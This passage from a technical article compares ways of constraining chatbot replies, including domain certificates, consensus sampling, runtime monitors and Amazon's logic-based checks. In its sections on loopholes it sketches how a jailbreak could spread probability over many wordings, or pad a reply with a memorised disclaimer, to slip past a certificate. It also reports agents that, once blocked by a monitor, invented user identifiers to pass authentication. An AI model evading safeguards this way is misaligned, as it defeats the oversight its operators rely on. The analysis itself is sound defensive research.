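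Emde and colleagues also measured how the certificate affects accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Each question has a "yes", "no" or "maybe" answer and a longer written answer. They counted a question as correct only if Llama 3 picked the right option and VALID accepted the written answer.

| Limit in the domain certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
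| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

VALID loses about one in eleven correct answers at 10⁻⁵ and about one in three at 10⁻¹⁰. The written answers come from the benchmark, so the scores don't measure how often a user would receive a correct answer in the model's own words.

The results were much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The score was 37.1% at a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style, since the reference model was trained on PubMedQA and gave many MMLU answers a low probability. They expect training on similar text to help. A pharmacy would therefore need vetted text that resembles the replies it wants, not just text about medicines.

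Some choices in the medical test also favour VALID. The researchers removed off-topic replies that could pass as medical, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on replies of at least ten tokens. They argue that this is realistic because current models are wordy, but a helpline often gives short answers, and the bounds are weakest for those.

A small in-domain model can perform worse than a general model, which is a reason not to deploy it on its own. In Emde and colleagues' toy task of sorting and changing strings of characters, a small model trained only on the target task produced valid sequences about 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless argues for models trained on a single domain, such as the analysis of one type of beam in engineering. It concedes that the edges of a domain are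 often fuzzy and that a formal decision boundary for such a model remains an open problem.

### One reply and the whole forbidden set

An attacker who wants help with tax fraud doesn't care about the exact wording, so the relevant risk is the total probability of all forbidden replies. Limiting the probability of each one does little to limit the total if there are enough of them. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the atomic limits would bound the total, but they reject this as impractical because the forbidden set is too large and too hard to describe.

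One of their examples overlooks the difference between the probability of a single reply and that of the whole set. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate a reply from a forbidden test set once a year, they recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, a single reply with this probability would appear about once every three years. But if the set contains 1,000 replies, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service would give a forbidden reply about 315 times a year.

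With a larger set, the bound can become meaningless. In the worked example, each off-topic reply of 20 tokens has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If there are 32 suitable choices for every token, there are 32²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ such replies, and the bound on their total probability is 1. An attacker could try to exploit this with a prompt that makes *L* vary its wording as much as possible. Each version would then be unlikely enough to pass the test, even if nearly all of them were forbidden. The certificate doesn't rule this out, though it is an open question whether a prompt can make a real model do this while it still writes usable text.

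For replies of length *N*, the summation by Vyas and colleagues would limit the total to 2^(*kN*) × *T* times the probability that the reference model itself writes a forbidden reply of that length. If that multiplier were 2⁶⁰, the probability would have to be below 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸, for the limit to be informative, and sampling could not establish this.

A fixed limit on the ratio would cap the total probability of a forbidden reply. If the software accepted only replies with a ratio of at most 1,000, and the reference model *G* wrote forbidden replies less than once in a million, the total would be below 0.1% for every prompt. However, *L* is given the question and *G* isn't, so *L* assigns even a good answer a far higher probability. If *L* makes each token only twice as likely as *G* does, the ratio passes 1,000 at the tenth token, and the helpline would refuse almost everything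 longer. VALID allows a higher ratio for longer replies, which makes it usable but prevents it from limiting the total.

The allowance creates another loophole, because any of it left unused on some tokens can be used on others. Suppose a reply starts with 40 tokens of a standard disclaimer that the reference model has nearly memorised, each with probability 2⁻⁰·⁵, and continues with 20 forbidden tokens, each with probability 2⁻⁸. The whole reply has probability 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹⁸⁰ under *G*, and the factor for 60 tokens at *k* = 3 is 2¹⁸⁰. The bound is exactly 1, so the reply always passes, although the last 20 tokens alone would have a bound of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

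Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which the user asks *L* to begin by repeating a string to which *G* assigns high probability. They reply that the attacker sees only whether the system answers, not the reference model's probabilities, and that a reference model trained on no text about bombs is very unlikely to favour correct instructions for making one. Both points make the attack harder, but a user can guess that a medical model was trained on many disclaimers.

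### Replies without their questions

The reference model resists jailbreaks because it doesn't read the prompt, but this also means it can't judge whether an answer suits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax adviser's chatbot. "Once a year." is a good answer to a question about how often a tax report is due and a terrible one to "How often should I shower?", but *G*(*y*) is the same in both cases. They suggest training *L* to write explicit answers that repeat the word "shower", which the reference model would give a low probability. VALID also can't enforce rule A, because that rule depends on what the user has asked.

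The reference model may also give similar probabilities to a statement and its opposite. Suppose it gives "can" a probability of 0.1 and "cannot" 0.3 in a sentence about drinking wine with a painkiller. If the rest of the sentence is equally likely either way, the probabilities of the two versions differ by a factor of 3, while the test for a 20-token reply allows a ratio of 2⁶⁰. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID can keep a model from discussing other subjects but probably can't align it.

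This matters for the pharmacy's Rule B. Emde and colleagues' example of text inside a medical domain begins with the recommended dose of paracetamol. A reference model trained on ordinary medical text would accept doses, so the pharmacy would first have to remove every dose from the training text. Even then, the model might learn "take" from advice about reading the leaflet and "two tablets" from descriptions of a packet, and give "Take two tablets" a high enough probability to pass.

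### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

VALID's claim to cover every prompt seems to conflict with a well-known negative result. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts will bring it out, and longer prompts do so more reliably. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it doesn't stop such prompts from working.

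The theorem rests on several assumptions. Wolf and colleagues describe the model's distribution *P* as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The bad component must have an average score of at most some negative number γ after every prompt. The two components must also be distinguishable, which means that each sentence written by the bad component gives, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that it came from there. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and its length in sentences is

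$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

The attacker fills the prompt with sentences like those the bad component would write. A language model continues text in the style in which it began, so each sentence shifts weight towards that component. If α = *e*⁻²⁰ (about one in 500 million) and β = 10, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for real models, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about *e*¹⁰, or 22,000. The odds are even after two sentences, and the bad component dominates after three. The formula gives 2.4 sentences for ε = 0.1.

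Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, as the theory predicted, and a protective instruction at the start of the prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a real model's distribution divides neatly into two components.

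The theorem also covers a system that draws *n* replies and sends the best one. The prompt then needs to be only (ln *n*)/β sentences longer, or 0.7 sentences for a thousand replies when β is 10. The system still has to send one of the replies, and nearly all of them are bad once the bad component dominates.

The theorem assumes that the system's replies follow the model's own distribution after it has read the prompt, which is not true of VALID. The general model *L* may satisfy every condition of the theorem, and an attacker may fully succeed in making it produce forbidden replies. But the software sends a reply only if it passes a comparison with the reference model, whose weights no prompt can change, and it can refuse if no reply passes. The theorem also doesn't apply to the membership standard, because if forbidden replies have probability zero, there is no bad component for a prompt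 to amplify.

VALID fully escapes Wolf and colleagues' theorem only for individual replies with a small bound. The theorem concerns the average over everything a model might write, while VALID limits the probability of each reply separately. If a prompt turned *L* towards a bad component that spread its probability over 2¹⁰⁰ wordings, the system could satisfy all its atomic certificates and still behave badly most of the time.

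Filters that only inspect finished replies have a related difficulty. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested several open and commercial models with filters that were allowed progressively more queries. More queries reduced the rate of harmful output, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. The study measured harm by matching keywords, so some of the replies still counted as harmful could be harmless ones that contain a listed word.

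### Agreement among several models

A successor, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025), does limit the total probability of a forbidden set. It also builds on Vyas and colleagues, but replaces the single reference model with a group of models, some of which may be unsafe. The owner only has to assume that at least *s* of them are safe and doesn't need to know which.

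The software picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and computes the probability of that reply under every model. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. It therefore rarely accepts a reply that is likely under one model but unlikely under the others. After *R* rejected replies, it refuses to answer.

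Suppose the pharmacy uses three models with *s* = 2 and *R* = 5, and the only possible replies are "Take two tablets" and "Please ask our pharmacist". One faulty model gives the dose 90% of the time, while the other two each give it 0.1% of the time. When the software draws the dose, it accepts it with a probability of 0.001 / 0.301, or about 0.3%. Overall, the system gives the dose 0.18% of the time and refuses 1.8% of the time. If it used a random model for each reply, it would give the dose 30% of the time.

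Kalai and colleagues prove that for any prompt and any set of unsafe replies, the system's risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In the example, this limit is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%. The limit covers the whole set of unsafe replies, and nobody has to define that set beforehand, so it could help with dangers that an inspector can't see, such as a message hidden in the choice of words.

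Unlike VALID's reference model, though, all the models read the prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because someone would have to plant a backdoor in more than *k* − *s* of the *k* models, while a jailbreak often works on many models at once. If a jailbreak raises the safest models' risk to 50%, the limit with *R* = 5 is 250%, so it no longer restricts the risk.

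The method also refuses too often when the safe models choose different words. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, since even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they write. Their experiments used artificial distributions and image generation, not conversations. A helpline's models would overlap much more if they chose among a few dozen fixed replies than if they wrote freely, but its pharmacist could instead remove the doses from the list of replies.

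*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends consensus sampling by recording the acceptance probabilities after failed draws and using them to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task. *SCOPE* (2026) uses conformal methods to recognise off-topic requests, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses features inside the network for the same purpose. Recognising these requests is a different task from limiting a model's replies, and VALID remains the clearest example of a reply certificate that no prompt can weaken.

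### Bounding the probability of harm

Emde and colleagues present their certificates as an answer to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's call for upper limits on harmful behaviour. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio argues that tests for bad behaviour are useful and that the law should require them, but that they are incomplete. He asks whether an AI system could instead be provably unlikely to take a harmful action.

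Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the technical version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025). They propose estimating, while the system is running, an upper bound on the probability that an action would violate a safety specification in the current context. A guardrail would block the action if this bound were too high. The bound has to allow for several plausible theories of the world because nobody knows which one is correct.

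For the helpline, the action could be telling a user that wine is fine with a certain painkiller. Suppose the evidence gives a 90% chance that the combination is harmless and a 10% chance that it injures one user in twenty. The average risk is 0.5%, but a cautious guardrail would use the 5% from the pessimistic theory as long as that theory remained plausible. VALID cannot make this distinction, because its reference model measures how familiar a sentence is and not what happens to someone who follows it.

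The drawback is that the guarantee now depends on a model of the world instead of a model of text. The owner needs a specification of harm, a set of theories that includes the true one or a close approximation, and a way to compute how plausible each theory is. Bengio and colleagues say that a probabilistic guarantee covering every context is a long-term goal. A pharmacy, by contrast, can train a small reference model on its own vetted replies within hours.

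## Checking conversations against rules written in logic

VALID cannot enforce rule A because it ignores the user's question. Runtime verification checks the whole conversation as it happens, so it can enforce the rule. A model checker searches every conversation that a script allows, while a runtime monitor follows only the one taking place. The monitor needs no model of the chatbot, so it also works when the chatbot is a learned model, but it proves nothing about other conversations.

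### Three verdicts

A monitor receives the events of a conversation one at a time and compares them with a rule written in logic. After each event, it returns one of three verdicts:

- "False" if the rule is already broken, whatever happens next.
- "True" if nothing that happens next can break the rule.
- "Inconclusive" if the outcome still depends on later events.

On the helpline, the verdict on rule B is inconclusive until a reply states a dose, and then it is permanently false. If no reply has done so, the verdict still can't become true while the chat is open, because the next reply might state a dose.

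### Blocking and detecting

A monitor can enforce a rule, and not just report breaches, if it checks each message before the user sees it and can replace any message that would break the rule with a permitted one. Some rules can't be enforced this way, as four examples from the helpline show.

| Rule | When the verdict becomes false | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| No reply states a dose | When a reply contains one | Replace the reply before the user sees it |
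| The reply to "are you human?" contains the disclosure | When the reply lacks it | Send the disclosure instead |
| The helpline discloses what it is at some point after the question | Never, while the chat continues | Report a breach when the chat ends |
| Users never type their card number | When a user types one | Report it, and stop the helpline from repeating the number |

The monitor can never step in to enforce the third rule, because a disclosure may always come later. The owner can make the rule enforceable by adding a deadline, such as "within two replies". The fourth rule concerns an event the helpline doesn't control, so the monitor can only limit the damage.

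Many chat services display a learned model's reply word by word as the model generates it. If the monitor checks only finished replies, the user will have seen the dose before the check is complete. To prevent this, the owner must either hold back each reply until it has been checked or use a monitor that can check unfinished text.

### RV4Chatbot

Gatti and colleagues knew of no earlier work on runtime verification of conversations between people and chatbots, apart from their own. Their framework, RV4Chatbot, adds a "decision wrapper" to the component of an intent-based chatbot that chooses the next action. The wrapper consults the monitor twice for each message:

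1. The classifier identifies the user's intent and extracts details, such as a position on the factory floor.
2. The wrapper sends them to the monitor. If the verdict is false, the chatbot explains the problem and waits for another message.
3. Otherwise, the chatbot chooses an action, and the wrapper sends that to the monitor before the chatbot carries it out.
4. If the second verdict is false, the chatbot again explains the problem and waits. If it is true or inconclusive, the chatbot goes ahead.

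The test case is the chatbot for laying out a factory floor. One rule forbids adding an object where the user has already placed one. Gatti and colleagues wrote it in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which can express rules that ordinary temporal logic can't:

```
AddObject = { let x, y;
    (msg_user_to_bot ∧ add_object(x, y))
    (msg_bot_to_user ∧ object_added)
    (not_add_object(x, y)* ∧ AddObject) }
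```

The first line in parentheses matches a request to add an object at position (*x*, *y*), and the second matches the chatbot's confirmation. In the third line, the asterisk means "any number of times", so no later event may add an object at that position. The rule then refers to itself, so the same restriction applies to every new object. If a user puts a robot at (3, 5) and later asks for a table at (3, 5), the verdict is false. The rule has no exception for removed objects, so (3, 5) stays forbidden even after the user removes the robot.

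A second rule covers requests such as "Add a robot on the left of Robot3", which are safe only if Robot3 is on the floor. A third requires the classifier's confidence in each message to exceed 60%. This gives some protection against misread messages, but if the classifier confidently mistakes "remove the robot" for "add a robot", the monitor checks the wrong event.

Gatti and colleagues built versions of the monitor for two chatbot platforms. In Rasa, the monitor is an extra policy, one of the components that score possible next actions. It takes 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration, but it can stop the chatbot only after the chatbot has carried out the wrong action. The researchers accepted this because avoiding it would have required deeper changes to Rasa. For Google's Dialogflow, a 190-line script generates a separate program that all messages pass through. This program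 queries the monitor before it sends an answer or performs an action, so it can prevent a breach.

The researchers repeatedly ran a 12-message conversation on both platforms with no monitor, with a dummy monitor that always returned "true", and with the real one. Monitoring added negligible delay. Their only statement about correctness is that "the monitor always works as expected". A script stood in for the factory simulation, and the messages, such as "Add a robot in front on the left" and "Remove box 0", never explicitly name the same place twice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many faults the monitor would catch with real users. Gatti and colleagues left chatbots that generate their own text to future work.

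### Monitors for learned models

Since then, researchers have mostly monitored agents, which are learned models that act by calling other software. A call to a booking system has a fixed format, so a monitor can read it without interpreting prose. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of such systems and their foundations, and consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules.

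The AgentSpec system prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and each rule took only milliseconds to check. Another system, Agent-C, uses constrained decoding to enforce rules about the order of calls, such as requiring a user to log in before the agent opens their records. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%. It also raised the model's task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%, because it makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one.

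Monitors that only block can do much worse. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, the monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, and some invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and note that it rests on a single study. Similarly, if a monitor on the helpline blocked "two tablets", the model might try "the same as yesterday".

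*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work after the agent has finished. A language model breaks the user's request into simple facts and looks each one up in the record of the agent's actions. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then combines the facts into a verdict. In one example, the user has $800 for a trip to Paris and wants the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300, which is within budget, but the hotel booking starts on 15 March and the flight lands on 16 March. The solver rejects the trip because of this one-day difference, which a language model acting as judge might overlook.

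Across three benchmarks, this method was on average 16.6% more accurate than language models that judged the record directly. When agents received its feedback, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. However, the verdicts counted as correct in these tests came from a vote among three language models, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. The scores therefore measure agreement with those models, whose mistakes the judge may share.

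### Testing a dialogue for contradictions

A chatbot's replies are harder to check because most of what matters is in the prose. Nieves and colleagues propose translating the dialogue itself into logic. A verification agent either questions the learned model directly or observes its conversation with a person, and collects three sets of formulas:

- Σ_P contains the protocol, such as which moves are legal and when.
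- Σ_D contains the claims made in the dialogue.
- Σ_V contains the safety rules and other properties to check.

The dialogue passes if no contradiction follows from the three sets together:

$$\Sigma_P \cup \Sigma_D \cup \Sigma_V \nvdash \bot$$

In their example, the verification agent opens a topic, and the model asserts first that *p* supports *q* and then that *q* supports *r*. These assertions give the formulas *p* → *q* and *q* → *r*. The safety rule is that *r* must not follow from *p*. Anyone who accepts *p* can infer *q* from the first formula and then *r* from the second, so the dialogue breaks the rule.

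On the helpline, *p* could be "this painkiller is sold without a prescription", *q* "it is mild" and *r* "you can drink wine with it". The chatbot says in one reply that the painkiller is mild because it needs no prescription, and in a later one that wine is fine because the painkiller is mild. Checking each reply separately would miss the forbidden step from "no prescription" to "wine is fine", because neither reply contains the whole step.

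The result depends on how the owner writes the safety rule. In ordinary logic, "*r* does not follow from *p*" becomes ¬(*p* → *r*), which means that *p* is true and *r* is false. This contradicts the dialogue. An owner might instead write *p* → ¬*r*, "if it is sold without a prescription, wine is not fine". The dialogue would then pass without contradiction, because all three formulas are true if *p* is false, that is, if the painkiller needs a prescription.

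Finding a contradiction also doesn't show what caused it. The possible causes Nieves and colleagues list are an illegal move, incompatible claims, a broken safety rule and a safety rule that is too strict. A dialogue without contradictions can still contain false claims. If the helpline consistently claims that wine is fine with every painkiller, the dialogue passes unless one of the other sets contains a formula that rules this out. Their position paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows how often the method would catch a real error.

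### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that translates chatbot answers into logic and compares them with a written policy, such as a staff handbook or an airline's refund terms. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes it as the first commercial guardrail for generative AI from a major cloud provider to use automated reasoning.

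Software translates the policy document into logic before the chatbot goes into service. It splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each one into variables and rules. The software then merges variables with similar descriptions, such as "length of service" and "time employed". The owner can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them. An SMT solver can also generate test cases from the rules, which let the owner compare what the rules imply with what was intended.

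AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example of a rule about parental leave:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

It means that anyone who works full-time and has been employed for more than 12 months is eligible. Each variable has a plain-language description, which can include instructions such as converting "2 years" to 24 months.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises *P* and a claim *C*. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the claim, and by default all of them must agree. The solver then compares the claim with the policy *M*:

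| Result | Condition | Example under the leave rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *C* follows from *M* and *P* | A full-time employee of 18 months hears "Yes, you are eligible" |
| Invalid | The opposite of *C* follows from *M* and *P* | The same employee hears "No, you are not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | Neither follows | An employee of 18 months who hasn't mentioned their hours hears "Yes, you are eligible" |
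| Impossible | *P* contradicts *M* | An employee claims to be both full-time and not full-time |
| Ambiguous | Too few translations agree | The models disagree about what the employee meant |

The rule doesn't state that other employees are ineligible. So if the chatbot tells a full-time employee of six months "Yes, you are eligible", the result is "satisfiable", not "invalid", even if the handbook's author meant to exclude that employee. An owner who blocked only invalid answers would let this one through.

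The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Pensioners get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no, because the price is normally $35.75. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar, which lowers the pensioner discount to 25%. If the pensioner buys $15 of credit for $9, the total is $35.34. The solver found this exception, while two of Anthropic's models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

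### Measured error rates

An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% soundness. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which is looser than its meaning in logic. The table gives some of their results on the ConditionalQA-logic benchmark. The number of approvals and the percentage of them that were wrong are calculated from the paper's counts.

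| Method | Answers approved | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three of three translations agree | 179 | 10 (5.6%) | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 205 | 14 (6.8%) | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 344 | 27 (7.8%) | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 396 | 30 (7.6%) | 32.4% | 98.2% |
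| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 49 (7.3%) | 55.0% | 97.1% |

The strictest setting wrongly approved ten answers, which is 0.6% of its 1,689 decisions, 1.8% of the answers it should have refused and 5.6% of the answers it approved. A customer who has just received an approved answer needs the 5.6% figure. The 0.6% figure makes cautious systems look better than they are, because a service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%.

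The strictest setting had the lowest rate of wrong approvals, but its advantage over the language models may be due to chance. It made only ten wrong approvals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. It also approved far fewer of the valid answers. The solver still lists the rules behind each verdict so that someone else can check the reasoning, a benefit these figures don't measure.

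AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. On this benchmark, the service's accuracy in the usual sense (the share of all verdicts that are right) was 42.4% in the strictest setting because it rejected so many valid answers.

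A "valid" result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine. Likewise, if the pharmacy's policy covers only deliveries, "We deliver on Saturdays, so take two tablets until then" could pass with the dose unchecked. The service lists the parts it couldn't translate, which the owner would have to treat as a warning. It only reports results, so the owner's software has to block the reply. It accepts only complete replies in US English.

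### Well-formed but wrong

AWS acknowledges that the translation step may contain errors, while the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is correct. The main objection to all methods that translate prose into logic is that a well-formed formula can mean something different from the original prose.

Suppose the pharmacy allows a dose only if a pharmacist has approved it. The correct formula is *dose* → *approved*. If a translator reverses it to *approved* → *dose*, the rule is still well-formed, but an unapproved dose doesn't break it. The solver would then certify replies that the pharmacy wanted to stop.

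Zhou and colleagues' example of a trip to Paris contains a similar error. The user wants the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formula requires only that it start no earlier. A booking from 17 March would therefore pass, even though it would leave the traveller without a room on the night of the 16th.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues gives figures for a related task, in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote 96.1% of the problems in correct syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These results come from one benchmark of whole planning problems, which leave more room for mistakes than a single rule, and newer models probably do better. Still, GPT-4o's results show that a syntax check reveals little about meaning. Dantas and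 colleagues found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% across open-ended subjects.

Asking several models and taking the most common translation can still produce an unsafe formula, because models can make the same mistake. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested this on security rules at AWS. Majority voting chose an unsafe formula in five of 20 cases judged by experts.

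Their alternative doesn't require an exact translation to enforce a rule safely. A formula stricter than the rule may block some acceptable behaviour, but it lets no violation through. They use a solver to determine which candidate translations imply which, and arrange them from strict to lenient. A language model then moves from a strict formula towards more lenient ones. At each step, it judges only whether the extra cases the next formula allows still satisfy the original sentence.

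For rule B, the candidates might be "no numbers at all", "no number followed by a unit" and "no number followed by mg". The third would allow "two tablets", so the language model should stop at the second. Stopping too early would make the helpline less useful but no less safe, because only a wrongly accepted step can let a dose through. However, even the strictest formula would allow "the same as last time", so the language model should reject that one too.

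This method chose no unsafe formula in the 20 cases, but with so few cases the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). Without the ordering, the same language model made an unsafe choice in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. For 152 further statements, a second language model flagged suspicious choices. The researchers inspected only the flagged choices and confirmed that three were unsafe, so they may have missed others.

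### Guaranteed safe AI

The same difficulty affects a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect the world, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Zhou and colleagues cite the proposal to support their view that formal proofs can avoid the weaknesses of learned judges.

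How well this could work for a chatbot depends on what the chatbot talks about. A world model for checking "Your order is on its way" can be little more than the pharmacy's order database. To check "You can drink wine with this painkiller", the model would have to cover the medicine, the user's health and what the user does after reading the reply. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would also need a model this broad to check the second reply.

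Sceptics can question the specification as well as the world model. Dantas and colleagues warn that a proof based on a wrong specification gives false assurance. *VeriCoT* (2025), which checks a language model's written reasoning in logic, notes that it can prove that the translated steps follow from their premises, but not that the premises or the original text are correct.

*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) responds by arguing that a language model extends formal methods to new subjects when it translates text for a sound checker, which still gives the final verdict. A learned judge, by contrast, wrongly accepts too many answers for a system that must keep violations below 1% of cases. The argument is strongest in mathematics, where people can write the theorem in formal language and the checker accepts only valid proofs. A chatbot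 needs a new translation for every reply, and Amazon's service approved 1.8% of the answers it should have refused even though its solver is sound.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) raises a problem that would remain even if every translation were perfect. People routinely infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. Suppose the pharmacy's policy is that nobody should drink any wine with a certain painkiller. "Don't drink red wine with it" follows from the policy, so a solver would approve it, but a user may conclude that white wine is fine. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such misleading conclusions, because these models tend to draw the same inferences as people. The final decision on a reply would then depend on a learned model, whose error rate would have to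 be measured rather than proved.

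## Scripted and learned chatbots compared in trials and in use

Proofs and monitors deal with which replies a chatbot may send. To find out whether people fare better with a scripted chatbot or a learned model, researchers run randomised controlled trials, which assign people to a version by chance. A few of these trials compared a scripted chatbot with the same chatbot using a learned model to write some of its messages.

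### Woebot with and without a language model

Woebot is an app that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as challenging a negative thought, in short conversations. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a rules-based version of the app with one that generated text, mainly with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The two-week trial ran in autumn 2023 with 160 adults in the United States. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, which makes the app.

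Users of the generative version never wrote to the language model directly. The software handled each message in four steps:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user meant to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the app offered a list of helplines and kept the message from the language model.
2. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the app's instructions, and steered the user back.
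3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
4. A content filter, a list of banned words and a format check examined the reply before the user saw it.

The rules-based version used the same danger classifier, so it was an intent-based chatbot rather than a purely scripted one.

| Measure | Generative version (81 users) | Rules-based version (79 users) |
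|---|---|---|
| Problems the app understood, according to the user | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Average satisfaction score | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Average score for the bond with the app | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of active days | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

The trial was too small to test for differences between the groups, and Campellone and colleagues give only descriptive figures, but the gap in understanding is too wide to dismiss. The rules-based app had to sort each problem into a category before asking whether it had understood, while the language model could paraphrase what the user had just written. When a user mentioned a stressful day and feeling depressed, the model replied that the stress of the day had left them feeling down, and the user agreed. Agreement with a paraphrase doesn't show that the advice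 that followed was better, and satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

After the trial, two reviewers read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, but they judged four undesirable. Three were in Spanish, sent to a user who had written a message in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were "hungover", and it suggested that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The app is for people with low mood, but its rules didn't cover favourable descriptions of heavy drinking. The reported success rate of 100% is correct only as a measure of compliance with those rules.

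### A diet coach with rewritten messages

In 2024, Li, Balloccu and colleagues ran a seven-week trial of a diet-coaching chatbot (*When LLMs Can't Help*, 2025). The basic version read users' food diaries and sent comments from templates. In the second version, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, reworded the templates for variety. The third version also offered counselling, written by a copy of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained on dietary problems and supportive replies. The three groups had 26, 27 and 28 members.

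Rewriting an approved message can change its meaning, so a pharmacist's approval of a template does not cover every rewritten version. The original chatbot told users who had asked about too short a period, "sorry, I need 3 or more days for this". With the researchers' first prompt, the model turned this into a cheerful request to allow at least three days, as if the user had to wait. Adding the purpose of each message to the prompt reduced such errors. Twenty people reviewed pairs of messages and preferred about 65% of the rewritten ones, but six of them noticed differences in meaning.

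The language model made little difference to the users. Li and colleagues compared the groups' progress on diet, mood and engagement in 33 statistical tests. Two were significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. In one, the counselling group did better on carbohydrate targets than the group with rewritten messages. In the other, the counselling group used the chatbot on more days than the basic group did, but the chatbot also offered them counselling every Friday. In all three groups, users sent less than half as many messages in the last week as in the first.

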